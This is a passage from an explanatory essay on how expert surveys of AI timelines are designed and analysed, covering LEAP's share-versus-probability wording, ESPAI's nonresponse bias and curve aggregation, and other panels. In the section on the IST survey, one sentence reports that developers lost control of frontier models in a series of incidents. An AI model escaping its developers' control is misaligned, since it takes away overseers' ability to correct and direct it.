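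The scenarios described capability, not adoption, and a capability counted only if it was reliable and cost no more than a professional's pay. Panelists then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match when the institute asks the panel in December 2030.

The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues presented these as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, and contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions. In a footnote, they described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

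An expected share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. Take a panelist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it does not happen, she still expects 20% to choose it, because some people are easily impressed. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

An answer of 36% from her would therefore mean a belief of 23%. Under the same assumptions, the published average of 23% would correspond to a belief of only about 4%. If panelists instead expected the future panel to be reluctant to choose "rapid", with 60% choosing it when it was true and 5% when it was not, the published average would correspond to a belief of about 33%. The survey did not ask how reliable panelists expected the vote to be, so there is no way to tell which figure is closer.

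The forum essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* used an election to show the difference between a forecast share and a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In the discussion below the essay, its author added a volcano example. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted since the survey, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so a respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%.

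That last step depends on how LEAP scores the answers. Someone naming the likeliest share should indeed say 100%. But LEAP scores these estimates by squared error, which rewards the average over all the possibilities, here 51%. For an event that nobody could miss, then, the expected share equals the probability, and the institute's reading would have been harmless. Unlike an eruption, "rapid progress" is a matter of judgment. Panelists in 2030 will have to weigh AI's ability to write novels against its ability to do plumbing, and they are bound to disagree.

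One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities in that discussion, arguing that a later crowd's judgment can stand in for the truth and that a vote makes it possible to reward good forecasts. The author agreed to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of three, and to state in the paper that the figures relied on this argument about a later crowd. By December 2, 2025, the institute had gone further and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

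The correction makes the text match the question, but it doesn't show what panelists meant. If the survey's writers could confuse a share with a probability, many panelists probably did too, after reading pages of description with the question at the top. Murphy and colleagues dropped another question in these waves, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% is probably a mixture of both readings, so it supports at most the claim that few experts thought rapid progress was the likely outcome. The report's broader claim, that experts expect slower change than company leaders do, has other support. For example, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to *grow* by 2% by 2030.

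The same question had a smaller discrepancy. It described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the shares were about 22% and 20% among those who took part in the first three waves. This probably made little difference, since the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the main mistake by explicitly asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer is still a forecast of a vote. A panelist might see an 85% chance of AGI before 2100, a 90% chance that a majority would recognize it if it existed, and a 25% chance that a majority would wrongly declare it if it didn't. That panelist should answer 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 80%, which is also the median expert's answer. Here the vote shifts the answer by only five points, but a more skeptical view of the panel would shift it further. Asking panelists separately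 for the chance that AGI will exist, by their own judgment, would remove the guesswork but add a question to the survey.

### Was the slow scenario slow?

The essay's author first objected that panelists had no option below "slow progress", which already included household robots and machines that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The author called this "nearly AGI or AGI outright" and wanted the lowest scenario to describe little or no progress. People who see only ambitious options may take them as a guide to what is reasonable and raise their own expectations, much as they start from an even split across the options a question lists.

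The report's author answered that "best matching" also covers any future below the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that three scenarios cannot cover everything without tiring people out, that other LEAP questions allow for a wider range, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

The first answer is logically correct, but it doesn't account for anchoring, which affects sophisticated people too. It also means that the 28% for "slow" includes both panelists who expected stagnation and those who expected kitchen robots. The last answer raises a further problem, because if panelists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, "slow" could mean a great leap to one and no change to another.

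The criticism now looks weaker for software than for robots. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the slow scenario was hardly far-fetched. The essay cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected household robots in mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. But the realism of the options doesn't show whether they swayed the answers. Measuring that would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

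### What repeated answers show

LEAP plans to ask its recurring questions about once a year. Wave 8 included the first repeat, a question on how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity one of the century (level 8) and agriculture one of the millennium (level 9).

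Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. If these shares describe the 264 and the changes follow a bell curve, one person's change has a standard deviation of a little under 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 were experts, since LEAP had only 60 superforecasters. Chance would then typically move the experts' average by about 0.06 levels. It moved by 0.20, so the shift is small but probably real. The 49 people whom Zhang's team matched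 between 2016 and 2019 were too few to show a similar shift.

People who stay on a panel may differ from those who leave, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves. The impact question also appeared next to the three scenarios in 2025 but in a survey about AGI in 2026, and neighboring questions can affect answers.

The repeat does not show whether forecasts of AGI dates have changed, because the AGI question has only one set of answers so far. The institute titled its post on Wave 8 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but it measured a change in the expected impact of AI. If LEAP repeats the AGI question on the yearly cycle, the first evidence of a trend will come in 2027.

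### Later waves and the missing wording tests

Two more waves followed by July 2026. Neither repeated the AGI question, but both asked panelists to forecast other outcomes assuming the slow or the rapid scenario comes true by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

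Using the scenarios this way avoids confusing shares with probabilities, because panelists assume the scenario. But a single overall figure requires the probability of rapid progress, so the difficulty returns. If we assume for simplicity that every future is either slow or rapid, the overall chance of catastrophe is 2.3% with a 4% chance of rapid progress and 4.6% with a 33% chance. Both the 4% and the 33% are compatible with the 23% from Wave 1, so the ambiguity in that question alone could double the result. And since "slow" includes considerable progress, the answers don't show what panelists expect if AI stalls.

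LEAP is well placed to measure how much its wording matters, because it can randomly assign different versions of a question within a panel whose earlier answers are on record. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had tested the order of options within questions and the default values on the survey's interactive charts, and that they planned experiments on question wording and order. The report's author repeated this plan in reply to the essay. The institute's posts on Waves 8, 9 and 10 include no results from these tests.

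A split-sample test could start with the AGI question, asking a random half of the panel for the year they expect AGI to exist and the other half for the year they expect most panelists to agree that it exists. The gap between the two medians would show how many of the years before 2050 come from the delay panelists expect between AGI existing and most of the panel agreeing that it does.

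## Who is invited and who answers

An experiment on wording compares groups drawn from the same pool of people, so it cannot show whether the pool is a good one. A survey team first draws up a list of people to invite, which statisticians call the sampling frame, and most people on it do not reply. A forecast can go wrong at either step. If the list leaves out people who know a great deal about AI progress, they will be missing even if everyone invited replies. A good list is also little help if only the enthusiasts on it reply.

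### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 replies

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors from its six venues and found email addresses for 92% of them.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses found | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 14% |

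Grace and colleagues report a 15% response rate, which excludes the 1,607 emails that bounced. Including them lowers the rate to 13.8%. The difference is small here but could be large for a survey with an old address list.

To test whether payment would raise the response rate, AI Impacts put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, which made the payment worth almost $190 an hour. Everyone also received an advance announcement and at least four reminders.

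Paying respondents raises the number of replies but does not necessarily make the sample more representative, because $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer at a technology company. In the *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the group offered more money replied more often but gave the same dates, people who are hard to persuade to reply probably think much like those who are easy to persuade.

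The team described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. The invitation did include the organizers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of recipients replied, whichever combination of logos they received. Grace does not treat this as a careful experiment, because other parts of the emails also changed.

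The vague phrase "the future of AI progress" in the invitation hides the questions about risk better than the questions about dates. A researcher who considers all long-range predictions about AI a waste of time could recognize the topic from that phrase and delete the email.

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. The 2022 edition got 17%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In the *FAQ*, Grace compares ESPAI with another recent survey of AI researchers that collected 53% more responses but had a response rate of only 4%. Low response rates are common, but they may still bias the results.

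### What a low response rate does to an estimate

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. For an average, its size is

bias = (1 − *r*) × (average among responders − average among nonresponders),

where *r* is the response rate. Suppose responders expect HLMI in 24 years on average and nonresponders, if someone could make them answer, would say 30. With a response rate of 15%, the bias is 0.85 × (24 − 30), or about −5 years. The survey would report 24 years when the average for everyone on the list was 29.

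A high response rate or a small difference between responders and refusers can keep nonresponse bias small. A survey with a 70% response rate is off by 6 percentage points on a question if its refusers differ from its responders by 20 points. A survey with a 15% response rate is off by only 1.7 points if the two groups differ by 2 points.

Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's 2008 meta-analysis covered 59 studies in which researchers could learn about the nonresponders, for example from official records. A survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias. Most of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, which all share one response rate. People skip a survey for reasons related to some of its questions but not others. A low response to ESPAI could therefore distort its answers about extinction while barely affecting its answers about laundry-folding robots, or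 the reverse.

The response rate limits what we can conclude from the replies without further assumptions. Suppose 15% of the people invited respond, and 40% of respondents agree with a statement. (In ESPAI, 41% gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction within 100 years.) The respondents who agree make up 0.15 × 40% = 6% of everyone invited. If all the nonresponders disagree, the true share is 6%. If they all agree, it is 6% + 85% = 91%.

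These limits are too wide to be useful, and nobody believes that the 85% who did not reply all think alike. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the limits. If AI Impacts had invited 200,000 people and heard from 30,000, the statistical margin of error would have shrunk to almost nothing, but the true share could still lie anywhere from 6% to 91%. Only evidence about the people who did not reply can narrow that range.

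### Comparing responders with nonresponders

AI Impacts collected some of that evidence by taking random samples of 369 responders and 589 nonresponders and looking up each person's gender, region, citation count, year of starting a PhD and type of employer in public sources. The table lists the groups with unusually low response rates. The rates in the third column were calculated using the overall rate of 15%.

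| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to everyone invited | Implied response rate | Effect on the forecast date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | 9% | Small |
| Women | 66% | 10% | Small |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% | Not significant |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% | 11 years earlier |

Some of these figures are rough. Only about one in ten of the people sampled were women, so at most a few dozen of the 369 responders were women, and the 66% could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The team also had to guess some details from web pages.

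A group's low response rate distorts the average only if its members also hold different views. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were the one group that clearly differed in both response rate and forecasts. They expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents as a whole.

Grace and colleagues do not give the share of invited authors who were in Asia, so assume that it was 40%. Because they replied at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 0.40 × 0.84 = 33.6% of the responders, which is 6.4 percentage points too few. Each missing point moves the average by a hundredth of the 11-year gap, so the total effect is

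0.064 × 11 years ≈ 0.7 years.

If Asian researchers were fully represented, the average date would be about eight months earlier. Even if 60% of the list had been in Asia, the correction would be just over a year. The correction is approximate because the headline date comes from averaging curves, not dates, and because some people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere.

The same arithmetic applies to industry researchers. If they were a quarter of those invited, their low response rate would leave them underrepresented by almost 10 percentage points. Their average date would then have to differ from everyone else's by about 50 years to move the overall average by five years. The industry researchers who responded showed no sign of such a gap.

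Regional differences matter much more for the choice of invitation list than for who replies. Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in all three editions they report. If one survey team drew 60% of its respondents from Asia and another drew 20%, an 11-year gap between regions would put their average dates 4.4 years apart. In 2016 the gap was 44 years, which would have put the same two teams up to 18 years apart even if they asked identical questions. The regions also differ on risk. In 2023 the median chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 10% among those educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in Europe or North America.

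### Differences nobody measured

Correcting for region, gender, seniority and employer assumes that, within each group, people who replied think like people who did not. Public web pages cannot show whether a senior professor in Toronto ignored the email because of a deadline or because they thought the subject was silly.

How large an effect could such an unmeasured difference have? Suppose that, out of every 100 people invited, 25 agree with a statement and 75 disagree, and that those who agree are twice as likely to reply. If 24% of the first group reply, that makes 6 people, and if 12% of the second group reply, that makes 9. The survey hears from 15 people and reports that 6 of them, or 40%, agree. In general, if those who agree are *k* times as likely to reply and make up a share *s* of the replies, the true share is

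*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*)).

If people who agree with a statement are twice as likely to reply as those who don't, a reported 40% means a true share of 25%. If they are half as likely to reply, it means 57%. A threefold difference widens the range to between 18% and 67%. Twofold is roughly the widest gap that Grace's team measured, which was between industry researchers and everyone else. To produce a gap that large, opinions about AI's future would have to affect willingness to reply at least as much as type of employer does, even though the invitation only hinted at the subject. That is possible, but 25% to 57% is already a cautious range.

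Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the concern that ESPAI may lean towards an alarmist view. For the forecast date, the equivalent concern is that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and reports that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But when asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the highest option, which described the subject as a particular interest. If all of them came from the safety community and gave dates 15 years earlier than the rest, removing them would make the average date later by 0.103 × 15, or about a year and a half.

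Besides that 10.3%, other respondents said they had thought about the subject "a lot", enough to have views of their own. Together the two groups make up 1,113 people, about 40% of the sample. Nobody knows the equivalent share among nonresponders. AI Impacts has a good check for the extinction questions. People who had thought little about the subject, and so are unlikely to have replied out of concern, gave the same median as the whole sample. The same check would work for the HLMI date, since the anonymized answers are public.

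Skeptics who don't reply are harder to allow for, because the survey doesn't record their views. If, hypothetically, 30% of invited researchers think human-level AI is very distant, but they make up only 15% of those who reply, and their dates are 40 years later than the others', the survey's average would be six years earlier than the average for everyone invited. Comparing responders with nonresponders would not rule this out, because the skeptics could have the same employers, regions and citation counts as everyone else.

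There is some indirect evidence on whether the people who answered were unusual. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, after seeing at most the first three pages. If all of them would have rejected a statement that 40% of respondents accepted, counting them would lower the share to 34%, so departures at this stage cannot have biased the results much. Only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, which is weak evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people with unusual views on timing.

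In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands contacted. Two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. The 12 were not a random sample of refusers, and even if they had been, two out of 12 would be consistent with anywhere from 2% to 48% of refusers having this motive.

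A survey team could learn far more by choosing a few hundred nonresponders at random and following up by phone to ask only the HLMI question. If 70% of them answered, the share of the original list whose opinions were unrepresented would fall from 85% to about 26%, apart from some sampling error. The calls would be expensive per person, but their total cost would be small compared with the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts spent on payments.

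### Safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033. Half of the 59 people who agreed to share their answers named a year between 2031 and 2036. The latest year anyone gave was 2045, two years before ESPAI's combined date for HLMI, 2047.

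The summit's survey defined AGI as a system, or collection of systems, able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The rest of its wording closely follows ESPAI's question on occupations, which gave a date of 2116. The step from "more than 90%" to "all" explains part of the 83-year difference between the two surveys' dates, since a similar step doubled the wait in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. But the safety leaders' date was only seven years away, and even quadrupling that wait would give a date far earlier than 2116.

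The gap is much smaller, at seven years, when the summit's answer is compared with answers to the HLMI question. The summit supplied the probability and asked for a year, as ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question does, and the half of ESPAI's respondents who were asked that way gave 2040. Some of the gap must reflect AI's progress between October 2023 and February 2026, and some must reflect the summit's looser definition, though that definition did include manual work. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

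The attendees are on this list partly because of what they believe about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around preparing for it. The attendees also gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the ESPAI median for the next 100 years. Some had read the meeting's memos before answering, which would tend to pull their views together. The group's median AGI date shows what dates safety organizations are planning around. It would be a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general think, although the attendees could still turn out to be right.

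### Foreign policy experts

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organization, published a survey under the headline *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*. The experts are foreign policy specialists, and CFR did not ask them when AGI will arrive. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, covers how many actors will be able to build frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) in 2035, how coherent international rules will be, and what might change either. CFR told respondents to treat the frontier as a moving target, so a person who expected superhuman machines by 2030 and a person who expected none this century could give identical answers.

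For Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of partner institutes abroad. It received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, of which 237 covered every section. Of the roughly 230 respondents who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. On a scale of one to five, 39% rated their knowledge of AI's technical developments four or five, compared with 73% for international relations. About 10%, or some 23 people, worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies.

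The age mix affected the main result. Overall, 54% of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of actors, and 46% expected it to stay with two or three.

| Age | Respondents | Expected frontier AI to stay concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

Without the oldest group, 57% would have expected concentration, reversing the headline majority. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split reflects a disagreement about technology. Some respondents may expect progress to keep requiring ever more computing power, which few can afford, while others expect cheaper methods. If so, a technical forecast shaped the answers, though most people in the group do not claim much technical knowledge. The list is still reasonable for questions about treaties and great-power conflict, which were CFR's main interest.

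The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another US think tank, asked a similar community more directly. For IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 111 officials, military officers and specialists answered questions on topics including the path to AGI and to machines beyond human ability. The survey's timing mattered as well as who was invited. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding few months. After the survey closed, developers lost control of frontier models in a series of incidents, which Tkeshelashvili is sure would have influenced the results.

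### Laboratory staff

Leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and only their staff and a few outside testers have used the stronger ones. An author-based list reaches only some of these people. An engineer who trained a frontier model in 2022 but published nothing that year at the six venues was not on ESPAI's list. Company staff who were on the list counted as industry, the group least likely to reply, though that group also includes thousands of researchers at companies with no frontier model.

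Inside knowledge is relevant to some of ESPAI's questions. Whether a narrow task, such as building a payment website, counts as feasible depends on what the best-resourced labs could do. A university researcher has to guess that, while someone at one of those labs may have seen the task done or watched unpublished attempts fail.

For distant milestones, an insider's advantage depends on what the insider knows. Suppose a company's internal models are eight months ahead of its public ones. An outsider who mistakes the public models for the frontier will forecast every milestone about eight months too late, which is a serious error for a milestone two years away but a trivial one for a milestone in 2047. Knowing the pace of progress helps more. If an outsider expects a milestone to take 20 years at the publicly visible pace, and an insider sees that the pace has doubled and expects this to last,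 the insider's estimate is 10 years.

Staff at these companies are also a selected group. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it, and many employees own shares whose value depends on investors expecting it too. Working with people who share a belief makes it feel more certain. An early date from laboratory staff therefore reflects both private evidence and what they already believed, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two.

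To separate them, a survey could ask the same staff about milestones a year or two away, where private evidence should help most, and compare their accuracy with that of outside researchers. If insiders did better, their longer-term forecasts would deserve more attention. Confidentiality should not be a major obstacle, because respondents can give a probability without revealing their reasons, and the survey team can publish only a combined figure for several companies.

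### Who is an expert on timing

Each of these lists defines expertise differently. Publishing at a leading venue shows that someone can do AI research, but when HLMI arrives depends on much else, including the price of computing power, progress in robotics, and the tasks that surgeons and shop assistants do. A specialist in the mathematics of optimization may know no more about these than an economist does. LEAP's mixed panel relies less on any one field's knowledge, and its four professional groups gave similar forecasts.

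In ESPAI, the most accomplished researchers gave much the same answers as other respondents, which suggests that knowledge of AI is not the main influence on those answers. Neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date for HLMI. Views on risk also varied little with seniority. AI Impacts reports that 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. Only people with 20 or more years in their field differed somewhat, at 48%.

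This agreement is reassuring about nonresponse, since it means the reluctance of busy, senior people to answer had little effect on the results. It is less reassuring about expertise. The likelier explanation seems to be that a career in AI research provides little practice at forecasting decades ahead, because researchers learn quickly whether an experiment worked but almost never find out whether a 20-year prediction was accurate. It is also possible, though it seems less likely, that a newly published doctoral student already knows whatever is useful for predicting AGI.

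## How raw answers become one headline date

To turn thousands of typed numbers into a date like "50% by 2047", survey analysts have to choose a curve for each person's answers, a way of merging the curves, and which merged result to publish. Adamczewski reworked the 2023 ESPAI answers to see how much each choice matters. The type of curve made almost no difference, but the other two choices moved the published dates by decades.

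Before this stage, Grace and colleagues filtered 17,793 sets of milestone answers in 2023 and discarded up to 1,356 of them, or about 8%. Most of the discarded answers were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. The team also corrected obvious mistakes, for example by changing "2033" to 10 when the question asked for a number of years.

### Drawing a curve through three points

Each respondent supplies three points, but the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale. Any two points determine both numbers, so the curve can't be adjusted to fit the third.

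Maria, the invented respondent, gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. The gamma curve through her first two answers happens to reach 90% at about 50 years, which matches her third. If her third answer had been 150 years instead, the same curve would put the chance by then above 99.99%, and no other gamma curve would match all three answers.

One respondent gave a 90% chance that the milestone would be within reach in 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. This cut the chance that it would still be out of reach from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

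Part of the fault lies in how the ESPAI team measured closeness. Their software minimized the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a ten-point miss costs the same anywhere on the scale. Moving someone from 50% to 60% is a mild distortion, but moving them from 90% to 99.98% changes what they believe. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* is

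−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

The loss is smallest when the fitted probability *q* equals the expert's answer *p*. Fitting 60% to an answer of 50% raises the loss by 0.02, while fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% raises it by 0.53, about 26 times as much. A gamma curve fitted this way still misses some answers, but it no longer matches two exactly while missing the third by a wide margin.

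Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The method for producing them is proprietary and used in a commercial forecasting tool, but the curves fitted to the ESPAI answers are public. The combined forecast did not change much with these curves, the log loss, or other standard families such as the Weibull distribution.

Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why the bad fits matter so little, but arithmetic explains much of it. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in some year, the average for that year is only 1.5 points too high, and curves that are too low cancel some of that error. The worst errors are also in the 10% and 90% answers, not the 50% answer, so they have less effect on the even-odds date.

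The 2116 date for FAOL lies far beyond the years that half of the respondents were asked about. It does not depend on the gamma curve in particular, but it still depends on the assumption that opinion about the distant future continues smoothly from three nearer points.

### Three ways to merge opinions

To merge respondents' curves, analysts can pick a year and combine the probabilities people give for it, or pick a probability and combine the years people name.

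The mean is a poor way to combine forecast years because a date can be arbitrarily late but not arbitrarily early. Müller and Bostrom reported both the mean and the median for their 2012 survey, which allowed any year up to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the mean 2183. With 170 respondents, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would add 17 years to the mean and leave the median almost unchanged. In ESPAI, where the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, a mean of years would be meaningless.

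ESPAI therefore averages probabilities, so someone who answers "never" counts as 0% in every year. Two alternatives are the median and the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasting researchers recommend. To compute the geometric mean, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and converts the result back to a probability.

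Suppose three experts estimate the chance of HLMI by 2050. Ben says 20% and Chloe says 90%. Ana first says 1%, then lowers it to 0.01%.

| Ana's answer | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.0% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 36.7% | 20% | 6% |

In the first row, the odds are 1/99, 1/4 and 9. Their product is 0.0227, its cube root is 0.283, and 0.283/1.283 is 22%.

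Ana has become a hundred times more doubtful, and the mean has barely moved. People who favor the geometric mean think such a large change of mind should affect the combined answer. But it should do so only if Ana's tiny number reflects what she believes, and survey respondents often type extreme numbers carelessly. In the forum discussion *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one commenter suggests that an answer of exactly 0% may stand for a very low chance, but that people who give a 100% chance of full automation by 2103 are probably overconfident.

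Analysts can't use the geometric mean on ESPAI's data without adjustment, because a single 0% makes the result zero, and for nearly every year many of the individual curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. They can cap the extremes, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but then the choice of cap largely determines the answer.

Adamczewski used such caps to show that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same forecast as a geometric mean that raises every probability below 10% to 10% and lowers every one above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski finds these caps too severe, since ESPAI itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. But because a typed zero is so ambiguous, there is a reasonable case for not letting it dominate the average.

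Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether you take the median of the experts' probabilities for each year or of their years for each probability. For example, if 101 experts give a median chance of at least 50% that HLMI will arrive by 2060, then at least 51 of them give a chance of 50% or more by that year. Those experts reach 50% in 2060 or earlier, so the median year for a 50% chance is also 2060 or earlier.

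### When opinion splits into two camps

The mean and the median are close when most people hold similar views. They separate when opinion is lopsided or divided.

Suppose 55 out of 100 experts give full automation by 2090 a 3% chance and the other 45 give it 95%. The mean is 44%, a view that none of them holds, and the median is 3%, which reflects only the larger group. If six experts then switch from 3% to 95%, the mean rises to 50% and the median jumps to 95%.

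The FAOL answers look much like this. In Adamczewski's charts for 2040 and 2060, a large majority gives a very low probability and a minority gives high ones, which pulls the mean far above the median. By 2080 and 2100, the answers form the two clusters, doubters and believers, that may reflect different readings of the question. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most people give probabilities close to 100%, while a doubtful minority lowers the mean. The HLMI answers are lopsided in the same way, but less so.

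The median curve starts later than the mean curve and then climbs faster, which makes the forecast look more certain. This is an effect of the aggregation method and does not show that any respondent was surer.

The doubtful minority greatly delays the later part of the FAOL forecast, because the mean cannot pass 80% while more than a fifth of respondents stay near zero. Using the original settings, Adamczewski found that the mean curve for FAOL reaches 80% in 2843, a date that averaging can produce without any respondent holding a view about the 29th century.

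The mean seems the better choice for planning when experts split into two camps. A planner who can't tell which camp is right and adopts the median of 3% would be dismissing 45 experts out of 100. The median is more attractive when opinions cluster around a single center, with a few extreme answers. Adamczewski rates the move to the median as having a high impact on the numbers but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

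### One date for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues publish separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski argues for merging them into a single forecast of when all tasks or occupations will be automatable. The merged version pools both groups' curves and takes the median. Because answers about tasks would otherwise make up 69% of the pool, it resamples the occupation answers to give the two questions equal weight.

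| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (occupations), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 in the middle row differs from the published 2116, although the method is nominally the same. Small differences in processing matter more for FAOL because its curve is so flat, taking 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, or about two years per percentage point. The 2025 paper gives the 2016 edition's FAOL date as 2136 in the text and 2138 in an appendix.

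Merging two questions should give dates that lie between theirs, and the 20% and 50% dates do. But the combined 80% date, 2103, is earlier than both of the dates it combines. The switch from mean to median must be responsible, because it removes the influence of the doubters who push those two dates later. The 55 years between 2048 and 2103 are therefore a poor measure of how uncertain researchers are.

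Adamczewski's main argument for averaging the two wordings is practical. Readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. A combined figure at least includes the answers they would otherwise leave out. There is also a statistical case for averaging. If both questions are imperfect measures of one underlying belief, their average should be closer to that belief than either is likely to be on its own.

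Adamczewski adds that Grace and colleagues already merge two wordings, because their headline dates combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. Anyone who objects to merging on principle would have to reject 2047 as well. This argument is only partly convincing, because the two formats share one definition of HLMI and so concern the same event, while the "every task" and "every occupation" questions might concern different ones. If some respondents took the occupation question to be about adoption, the merged pool includes forecasts of something else.

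The stronger objection is that the researchers may have no stable belief to measure, in which case the average depends on which questions the survey team happened to write. If AI Impacts added a third wording about 90% of tasks, the combined date would probably move earlier even if no one changed their mind. Weighting the two existing wordings by how many people answered each would probably do the same. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable", but argues that some aggregation is necessary to produce useful results and wants the separate results kept available.

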